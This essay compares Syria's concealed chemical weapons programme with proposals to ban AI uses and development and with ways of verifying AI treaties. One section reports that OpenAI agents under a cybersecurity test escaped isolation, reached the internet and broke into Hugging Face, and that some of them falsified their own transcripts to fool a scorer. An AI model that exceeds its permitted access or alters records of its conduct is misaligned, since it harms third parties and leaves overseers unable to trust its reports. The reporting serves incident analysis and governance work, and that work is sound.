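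The best evidence that Syria had kept or rebuilt part of its arsenal came from its attacks. After the IIT blamed the Syrian air force for dropping sarin on Ltamenah in March 2017, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons. Syria had supposedly given up its nerve agents three years before the attack, so it must have hidden sarin or the means to make it, or started production again. Any of these would have broken the treaty. Syria did none of what the Council asked, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended its right to vote.

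### The search after Assad

OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025, three months after Assad fell. By then, besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, including some declared ones, and collected 19 samples.

Inspectors could now also question people who had worked on the weapons. The OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) reports that these interviews supported the organisation's earlier conclusion that Assad's government had not declared the whole programme. The OPCW responded by starting a new inventory of every site, munition and piece of equipment, instead of trying to correct the old declaration.

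One find in 2025 was a group of decaying barrels under the soil. Samples taken in August contained a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Inspectors returned in January 2026, took four more samples and found a second agent.

The new government also gave the OPCW 34 sealed boxes of documents on 15 January 2026 and another three boxes, which held more than 7,500 pages, in March. Asharq Al-Awsat quotes Raed al-Saleh, the Syrian minister for emergencies and former head of the White Helmets rescue service, as saying that the total had passed 100,000 pages by November.

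The search was still slow. Some sites had mines around them, and *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) notes that Israel bombed suspected chemical stockpiles after Assad's fall to keep them from "radicals". The United States and Israel then began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, which forced the OPCW's staff to leave Syria on 17 March. They returned in the spring, and in early May a team visited several high-priority sites in central Syria and near the northern coast.

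### The munitions found in May 2026

On 24 May the OPCW reported that the team had found "dozens of undeclared chemical munitions such as aerial bombs and rockets", along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's mission to the OPCW reported 54 aerial bombs similar to those used at Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions similar to the rockets fired at Ghouta in 2013 (Karabacak and Demir, 2026, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*). The total of 79 is consistent with the OPCW's "dozens", but the exact count comes from Syria.

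The rockets strengthen the case that Assad's army carried out the Ghouta attack, because they show that the government's programme had weapons of that type, but they do not prove who fired the rockets that landed there. According to UN News, Russia's delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly and had "long ago compromised itself".

The bombs and rockets were empty, but they still counted as chemical weapons because the CWC also bans munitions specially designed to release toxic chemicals. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told The National (2026) that this was the first time anyone had recovered such munitions before they were used against Syrians. That is an important achievement, although the munitions would have had to be filled before use. Searchers also found ingredients for sarin, but these do not account for all the agent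 that may be missing.

Britain's representative went further, telling the Security Council that the discovery disproved Assad's claim to have had no active programme after 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. The munitions show that Syria's declaration was false, but they do not by themselves show that the programme was active after 2014, because a bomb casing could have been in storage since before 2013. The sarin attacks of 2017 are better evidence that it was.

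### Destruction and the return of voting rights

In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to include the empty munitions, another production facility, two storage facilities and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents. On 9 July the Executive Council decided by consensus to restore the rights that Syria had lost in 2021. The United States and Russia both welcomed the decision at a Security Council meeting in September, according to the UN's record of the meeting, *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

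The members had made the return of these rights conditional on a full account of the programme. In November 2025 they allowed the Executive Council to consider progress instead, and added that this would not set a precedent. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, an analysis from September 2026, still counts 19 unresolved issues. The Council rewarded Syria for cooperating before it had given a full account. This was reasonable, since the officials who had lied to the inspectors were no longer in power, but the OPCW can no longer offer those rights in return for the rest of the account.

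In August, inspectors checked that the weapons in storage matched Syria's new declaration and then verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. They had last verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions in 2014. The Syrian state news agency, SANA, reports that the 42 bombs came from the find in May. If Syria's count is right, 12 of the 54 bombs and all 25 rockets remained.

On 23 November al-Saleh told the OPCW's members that Syria had also destroyed a first "chemical missile" under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026). He may have meant one of the rockets or, loosely, the bombs destroyed in August.

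Russia told the Security Council in September that all this could have happened much earlier if the OPCW's staff had acted in good faith instead of dragging out the process. The finds make that hard to believe, because they show that the inspectors were right when they said for years that the declaration was incomplete. Assad's officials could have ended the dispute at any time by telling the inspectors where the weapons were.

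### Use and concealment compared

| Question | Attacks | Hidden stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| When did outsiders first suspect a breach? | Within hours, from victims, doctors and films | From 2014, when inspectors began checking the declaration |
| What did they know before Assad fell? | Which chemical the attackers had used in many cases, and who was responsible in some | That the declaration was incomplete, but not where the weapons were |
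| Was it hard to identify the culprit? | Often, and Syria and Russia disputed the findings | No, because the declaration was Syria's own |
| When did inspectors obtain the weapons? | Sometimes within days or months, as fragments or cylinders | In May 2026 |
| What was the penalty before Assad fell? | Two rounds of American missile strikes, sanctions and the loss of voting rights | The loss of voting rights, but only after the IIT had blamed Syria for sarin attacks |

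The inspectors had therefore detected the hidden breach long before they found the munitions. Under the deterrence condition set out at the start, detection and attribution were both fairly likely, and punishment was again the weak point. But concealment gave Assad an advantage that open use did not, because it let him keep the weapons even after the inspectors had caught him lying about them. Other governments could punish him for an incomplete declaration, but they had to find the weapons before they could destroy them.

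In Syria, the ban held no better against the use of chemical weapons, which is visible, than against their hidden production. Assad's forces carried out most of their chemical attacks after Syria joined the CWC, although they must have expected people to notice. The attacks were easier to investigate because they were visible, but this helped the victims much less.

The comparison is limited because outsiders could see the attacks better than the stockpile partly as a result of who held the ground. Most of the attacks hit areas that the opposition held, where doctors and rescuers could collect evidence, while the government kept its weapons in areas it controlled. This effect is hard to separate from the difference between use and storage, since a government usually attacks territory its enemies hold and stores its weapons on its own.

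The other limit is that the attacks helped to expose the stockpile. Syria joined the treaty and declared its weapons only because of the Ghouta attack, and the sarin used at Ltamenah later showed that it had not given up everything. If Assad had never used gas, inspectors would have had no declaration to check. A state that makes chemical weapons and keeps them in storage may be much harder to catch than Syria was.

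### What cooperation made possible

With the new government's help, inspectors found in 17 months what they had failed to find in the previous decade, when Assad's government also claimed to be cooperating and held two dozen rounds of talks with them. This is strong evidence that access to sites, archives and former staff makes inspections far more effective. But Syria's new leaders were exposing an enemy's crimes, so the case is only weak evidence that inspectors could catch a government hiding its own weapons. The new leaders wanted to regain their voting rights and put Assad's officials on trial, and by October 2026 they had 18 suspects in custody, including senior officers.

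Even a government that cooperates with inspectors may be unable to give a full account of its weapons. Flatoff reports that Katoub told Arms Control Today he did not believe Syria would ever be able to submit a 100 per cent accurate declaration. Assad's officials hid or destroyed records, and Israeli bombs may have destroyed weapons that nobody had counted. As in Iraq, a search that finds no weapons may therefore be weak evidence that none remain.

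The number of sites adds to the difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that three of 100 suspected sites hold weapons and that inspectors visit 20 at random. They have about a 49 per cent chance of finding at least one of the three, but only a 0.7 per cent chance of finding them all. Real inspectors do much better because documents and witnesses tell them where to go first. But a successful search of a few sites is still poor evidence that the rest are empty. In early November 2026 an OPCW team identified more equipment that had probably been used to make or use chemical weapons.

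Some items have also disappeared under the new government. After OPCW inspectors visited the Aleppo area in late January 2026, the Syrian army began investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a location that Syria had reported to the OPCW. In May the OPCW was still waiting for the final results. If the missing cylinders are industrial gas cylinders like those dropped on Kafr Zeita and Douma, an inspector who found one in a factory yard might not recognise it as part of a weapons programme.

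## 2023 to 2026: proposals to ban AI uses and proposals to ban AI development

An industrial gas cylinder becomes a chemical weapon when somebody means to use it as one. Artificial intelligence (AI) poses a similar problem, because the same system can help a chemist design a medicine or help a government spy on its citizens. Some lawmakers and campaigners want to ban particular uses of AI, while others want to stop companies and states from building certain systems. Both groups call their proposals "red lines".

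### Uses, development and behaviour

A use-based red line forbids a certain use of an AI system, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Geneva Protocol was a use-based ban. A development-based red line forbids building or training a certain kind of system, however its owner plans to use it. Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

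Some proposals fall between bans on use and bans on development, and forbid certain behaviour by the system, such as copying itself to other computers without permission. Such behaviour can happen without anyone wanting it. A developer could, without intending or knowing it, train a system that can copy itself, whereas no state stockpiles nerve agent by accident. Testers might discover this ability before release if they run the right test, but otherwise the first sign may be an incident.

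The wording of such a ban determines when it is breached. A rule that no system may copy itself is broken when a system does so, but a rule that no system may be *able* to copy itself is broken when a system gains that ability during training, perhaps months before anyone tests for it.

The four stages of a chemical weapon only partly apply to AI. Training corresponds to development, but production hardly exists as a separate stage, because anyone who has a model's weights can easily copy them. Germany needed a large plant and several years to build a stockpile of tabun, and outsiders might have noticed the plant or the long effort. Someone who downloads or steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run the model.

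### What the main texts ban

The European Union has legally binding bans on some uses of AI. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits practices including social scoring that leads to unfair treatment, manipulation that causes serious harm, and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. An amendment also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For most of these practices, the Act bans selling a system as well as using it, so a regulator can step in before there is a victim. The Act does not cover systems that serve only military or national security purposes.

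In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, with no inspections or penalties.

Chinese and Western scientists had met in Beijing that March for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposed five lines, most of them about how AI systems behave. No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, give substantial help to people making weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. The fifth line forbids systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four. The scientists wanted developers to show, by tests or mathematical proofs, that their systems would stay within the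 lines, whereas in Syria the inspectors had to find the gaps in the declaration themselves.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil society groups launched in September 2025, asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW. The organisers give examples of possible red lines without endorsing a particular list. Some examples would ban uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and others would ban behaviours of AI systems. Two of the behaviour examples would also restrict development, because they would forbid building systems that can replicate without authorisation or that people cannot shut down immediately.

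The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence concerns only development. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely and strong public support for developing it.

Other writers have drafted treaties that would define such a ban with numerical limits on computation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes forbidding the development of any system that needs more than an agreed amount of computation. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. It measures training in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic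 operations a training run takes, and would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission.

This draft would let owners keep and run the models they already have but not build more advanced ones. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit, and the weights of many were public, so Scher and colleagues thought it too late to stop people from using them. The draft would only limit further training of these models to 10²³ FLOP. The Geneva Protocol did the opposite, banning the use of chemical weapons while letting states build up their stocks.

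| Text | What it would ban | Stage | Who would notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Listed practices, such as social scoring | Sale and use | Customers, victims and regulators, if the practice is open |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI | Use | Probably nobody outside the armed forces |
| IDAIS, 2024 | Five kinds of dangerous behaviour or ability | Mostly behaviour | The developer's testers, or victims of an incident |
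| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | No fixed list | Mostly use and behaviour | Depends on the line |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Development | Left open |
| Miotti, 2023 | Development above a compute cap | Development | A new agency, still to be negotiated |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that would get round the limit | Development | Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers |

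With chemical weapons, use was usually the easiest stage to see, but this is less true of AI. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips is hard to hide, while outsiders have almost no way to tell whether software has taken over part of a nuclear launch decision.

### The deadline at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, governments had announced no agreement of the kind the Global Call asked for. Its organisers had also described a smaller step for the end of the year, in which the UN General Assembly or a group of willing states would invite or launch negotiations on a treaty.

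Senior UN officials were still asking governments to agree on basic limits and verification for AI. In September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). On 24 November the Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). That deadline is about eleven months later than the Global Call's.

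Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, have gone on much longer. Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by 2026. Brazil and six other countries proposed to start them at a conference in Geneva in November. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

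This result is discouraging for people who hope that countries will easily agree to ban particular uses of AI. Most countries at the conference supported a treaty, and a ban on using autonomous weapons would not affect civilian AI. But the states that expected to gain most from the weapons did not want to be bound. The delegates of the 1920s had accepted a ban on gas partly because they thought they would give up little by doing so.

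### The case for banning uses

A ban on an AI use targets a harm that people can recognise. Someone who has lost a benefit because of a social score, or found a fake nude picture of herself online, can go to court, and the judge does not need to know how the model was trained. Existing law mostly works this way too, in that fraud is a crime whether a person or a machine writes the letters.

Red lines on use also leave researchers free to build and study systems. The case for that freedom is stronger for AI than it was for nerve agents, because a model that could help a criminal is also useful to millions of other people. The Global Call's organisers argue that even rival governments can agree on red lines, because they all want to avoid disasters that would cross borders.

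One objection is that a forbidden use of AI may leave no trace of its own. Investigators can confirm sarin poisoning from a victim's blood, but they cannot tell from his wounds whether a soldier or a program chose him as the target. To find out, they would need the weapon's software or records, which the attacker controls. A secret police force that uses AI to read citizens' messages may leave even less evidence for outsiders.

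AI developers can sometimes see uses that outsiders cannot, because many customers use models that run on the developer's own computers. Developers can also write limits into their contracts. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the American AI company Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. But this control depends on a developer's willingness to lose business, and developers cannot see how people use models they have downloaded.

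Critics also object that a ban on use acts too late. For many harms, it does not need to act earlier. A law against fake intimate images can do a lot of good even if some people break it, because the police can punish offenders and discourage others. But this defence fails if a single breach could cause irreversible harm.

### The case for banning development

Scher and colleagues rest their case on that possibility. They believe that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably share human aims, and that one with other aims might kill everyone, so a treaty against superintelligence must not fail "even once". They contrast this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which people generally credit with limiting the number of nuclear states even though four more countries acquired the bomb. Deterrence does not help if the breach kills those who would punish it, or if the violator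 wrongly expects its system to be safe.

Their other main argument is that a treaty only has to control training if it takes effect before a dangerous model exists, whereas afterwards it has to control everyone who might run a copy. In 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to do research that would speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could let people keep running them. Models have become much more capable since then, and a treaty signed today might already need to restrict some of the work they do.

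People disagree about whether the danger justifies a treaty. Scher and colleagues consider the risk of human extinction from AI far too high to accept, pointing out that many experts put it at around 10 per cent. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at every task. But most of those surveyed put the chance lower. A government that believed the majority might still want a treaty, since even a 1 per cent chance of extinction is terrible, but it would have more reason to consider less drastic measures first.

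Computation is also only a rough measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. Their limit is slightly below the computation used to train the leading models of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. The treaty would forbid training another model on that scale, although the existing one has not caused a catastrophe. They defend the low limit as a margin for error, because better methods will produce more capable models from the same computation.

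Those better methods create the hardest problem for a compute cap. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s, a powerful AI chip made by Nvidia, without monitoring. At a realistic speed, these chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. To reach the ban they would need

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years. But the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling to a third each year. After three more years at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 1/27 of the time, which is about 27 days. The legal limit would be the same, but much more capable models would fit under it.

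This is why Scher and colleagues would ban research into better training methods as well as large training runs. The League of Nations' advisers had ruled out a ban on poison gas research, and the CWC forbids research only if it is aimed at making weapons. The MIRI draft would forbid whole topics, whatever the researcher's purpose, though it would allow work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis.

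Critics can reasonably worry that a government with the power to track chips and question researchers would abuse it. Scher and colleagues concede that the draft creates this risk but think the alternative is worse, because even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners might give a handful of people permanent control over everyone else. Their reply is convincing only to readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who doubts that would be accepting certain surveillance in return for a speculative benefit.

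They also admit that no government had the political will for such a treaty at the time of writing. They propose starting with confidence-building and openness, and then adding the restrictions in stages.

### Banning by purpose when one model serves every purpose

A ban by purpose, like the CWC's general purpose criterion, can cover things that nobody has listed or invented yet. Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers social scoring by any method, so lawmakers do not have to amend it each time engineers invent a new kind of model. A ban by purpose also works well against systems with a single use, such as an app that makes nude pictures out of ordinary photographs. Such an app is a little like sarin, because its purpose is clear from what it does.

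A general model is closer to chlorine, but its purpose is even harder to establish. The size of a chemical stock can indicate its purpose, but a single copy of a model is enough for lawful or unlawful use, so counting copies reveals little. At Kafr Zeita, someone had to fit a metal frame to the gas cylinder before dropping it, whereas a user may need only a few sentences of instructions to turn a general model to a harmful purpose. The user can type those instructions years after the developer finished its work and delete them the same day.

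In these cases, the user decides the purpose. A ban based on purpose can cover the user and a company that adapts a model for a forbidden job, but the original developer can truthfully say that it built the model for general use. Controlling models that are good at chemistry would not be enough either. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention* (2025), a Harvard Sussex Program statement to the OPCW's members, points out that people also use AI for planning, logistics and communication, all of which could help someone carry out a chemical attack.

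A ban based on purpose is least useful against accidents, because the developers of a superintelligence might sincerely want to cure diseases. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so their draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Under the CWC, by contrast, quantity is only a clue to purpose.

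Such a rule is much easier to apply, but it also catches harmless projects. The draft therefore lets the treaty's technical body grant exceptions, for example for medical technology and self-driving cars. That body would then have to judge what a large model was really for, which the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What writers on AI take from the chemical weapons ban

The Global Call's organisers cite the CWC as evidence that governments can agree on binding rules, and point out that the OPCW has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile. Those stockpiles did not include the bombs Syria had hidden.

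An essay published by the Hoover Institution is more doubtful. It argues that governments could clearly identify and ban chemical agents, whereas AI weapons are "too diffuse to ban outright". The case of chlorine shows that this contrast is too sharp. But AI is more diffuse than chlorine, so the essay's doubt about an outright ban is reasonable.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a closer parallel for controls on AI chips, and a strong one, in the CWC's controls on precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons. In one way chips should be easier to control than chemicals. Scher and colleagues note that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, while factories all over the world make chlorine. The analogy is weaker for training methods, which are also an ingredient of advanced AI but can spread in a published paper.

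These writers also disagree about inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) lists the OPCW's power to carry out challenge inspections among the measures that have been crucial to arms control, although no member is known to have requested one. Scher and colleagues also borrow challenge inspections, but they caution that a precedent shows a measure is politically and practically possible without guaranteeing that it will work.

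The MIRI draft's version of challenge inspection is also weaker than the CWC's in one important respect. The CWC requires a large majority to stop an inspection, whereas the MIRI draft requires every member of the governing council to agree before one can begin. The first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres.

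## 2025 to 2026: how AI breaches came to light, and what could reveal hidden development

A treaty on AI would depend less on inspectors if outsiders could see harmful uses of AI as easily as they can see most gas attacks. Several incidents in 2026 are a first test of whether they can. In the best documented one, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into another company's computers while their developer was testing them. No treaty forbade this and the developer had not intended it, so the case is better evidence of how accidents come to light than of how a deliberate attack would.

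### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents belonging to the American AI company OpenAI broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some of their safeguards for the test. In a technical report that August, OpenAI called the attack an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their test tasks.

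Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through software that uses AI to sort its security alerts, and announced it on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used another AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. They concluded that a swarm of AI agents had carried out the attack, but they did not know whether somebody had misused a commercial model or run a freely downloadable one.

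OpenAI did not suspect its own agents either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later its monitoring raised an alert about strange activity in its research systems, but nobody connected this with Hugging Face at first. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

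Attribution therefore took nine days from the first break-in, compared with 205 days for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. It was this fast only because OpenAI searched its own files and told the victim what it had found. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI through the server's name, but the name would have been weak evidence because attackers often work through other people's computers, as these agents had. A developer that had ordered the attack would have been very unlikely to ask the victim to cancel the stolen credentials.

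### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal software service, staff discovered that the agents had also taken control of it. They shut the service down and reported the flaw to the software's maker. They resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

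Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says its incident managers did not know how much the agents were communicating. Like the Japanese police in the winter of 1994, OpenAI had important evidence before the attack and did too little with it.

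Outsiders had little chance of noticing these earlier episodes, because most of the activity happened inside OpenAI's network. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs them from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August, ten weeks after its staff first saw agents getting out.

The table adds three cases from other targets or developers. One involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

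| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Who knew, and when | When others heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet during training | May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | August |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal service | 26 June to 4 July | OpenAI, from alerts on 27 June and 5 July | Software's maker on 6 July, public in August |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, and OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
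| OpenAI agents take over parts of OpenAI's research systems | 9 to 19 July | OpenAI, from an alert on 19 July | By August |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July | 30 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI, in August | Australian government on 10 September |
| A case at Google | May | Google, by September | September |

In three of these seven cases, all inside OpenAI, the developer's own records were essentially the only evidence. Hugging Face announced its breach five days after the first break-in. The three cases at the bottom of the table took between ten weeks and about four months to come out, and in the Medicare case OpenAI knew for at least ten days before it told the government. Good records kept by the victim seem to have made a large difference, though there are too few cases for a firm rule, and the dates do not show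 whether other victims had noticed something and kept quiet.

### Records that the agents could alter

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to examine what the agents had done. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

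The investigators could read about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which is a kind of evidence nobody has after a gas attack. They judged from these that the agents' actions were aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scoring worked, and less at stealing the answers. In Syria, by contrast, the OPCW's investigators could not establish who had ordered the attack on Kafr Zeita even after nine years.

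However, the agents could alter the record of their own conduct. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR found false entries, all on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked. By contrast, anyone trying to fake the chemical tags in a victim's blood would first need access to the samples. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable.

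The inquiry also depended on the company under investigation. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that some of its drafting decisions were influenced by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. The UN's experts in Damascus in 2013 had a similar problem, since they needed visas from the Syrian government, which was itself a suspect.

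METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst ones. Like counts of secret weapons programmes, this count is a minimum, because it leaves out incidents that developers missed or did not report.

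### Checking the data centres that states declare

Developers train leading models on thousands of specialised chips for months at a time, and the chips need power, cooling, buildings and staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how states could use these needs to check on one another. Each state would declare its large groups of AI chips and what it used them for. Monitors would have to establish four things: that the declared work took place, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no secret work, and that there were no unknown data centres. A violator will cheat wherever monitoring is weakest, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest of these four checks would detect cheating.

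Monitors would do most of the first three tasks at declared sites. They could attach devices that record the data passing between chips or the power the chips draw. They could also repeat random parts of a training run on computers they trust and compare the results with those the developer declared. If the chips used far more power than the declared work required, somebody was probably running something else. These methods have margins of error, so they could miss a small violation.

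Such monitors might learn valuable secrets, a problem Coe and Vaynman described for arms inspections in general. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative defines an ideal scheme as one that proves compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine the design of every device and let only a very short result, such as "pass" or "fail", leave the site. If this works, the state under inspection could accept much closer monitoring than it could from a human inspector taking notes.

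That is still far from certain. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. But Baker and colleagues note that engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of the devices, and expect violators to be able to get around them until research advances substantially. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) allows for some of this by making pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to IAPS, a think tank that contributed to the work.

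### Finding the data centres that nobody declares

The fourth task, finding undeclared data centres, most resembles the search for a secret chemical plant. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider it the part of a treaty most likely to fail as violations come to need less computation. They compare sites of different sizes, measured by the number of H100 chips with the same computing power.

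The last two columns of the table below show how long each site would need to reach two proposed limits on training. MIRI's draft treaty sets the lower one, and two other proposals set the higher one. As in the calculation for 16 chips in the previous section, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so

time = limit ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵).

| Site, in H100s | What outsiders could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
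|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | 116 days | 317 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | A modest building with a very large cooling plant, drawing about 10 megawatts | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | A site drawing about 130 megawatts | 3 hours | 116 days |

These times are too short for the larger sites, because they assume that the chips work together without any loss. Even so, a violator would need a site of the size that is hardest to hide to break the higher limit within a few months, but could break the lower one in four months with only a container. A strict limit covers more of the models that might be dangerous, but satellites can do much less to enforce it.

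Cooling equipment reveals large data centres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres and may need a row of towers, which would be unusual for a building of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching satellite images for data centres recognised all the sites above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. They caution that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

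The test also involved data centres whose owners were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Baker and colleagues are more sceptical about satellites and treat them, along with inspections of suspicious sites, only as a supplement to other methods. The two views are compatible, because the main problem for a treaty would be owners who hide their data centres.

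*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could install enough equipment underwater for a training run on 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. Heat would rarely reveal the site unless the water was very shallow or calm. Underwater microphones or visits by maintenance crews might reveal it, and the construction would be difficult to conceal. A data center in a disused mine would be easier to maintain, and the mine's owner could pass off the construction as mining.

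Power use does not reliably reveal hidden AI development. An electricity company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A larger site could generate its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more than the 130 megawatts that 100,000 H100 chips need. They also estimate that the computing power chips deliver per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing power would need about 32 megawatts after three years.

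### Following the chips

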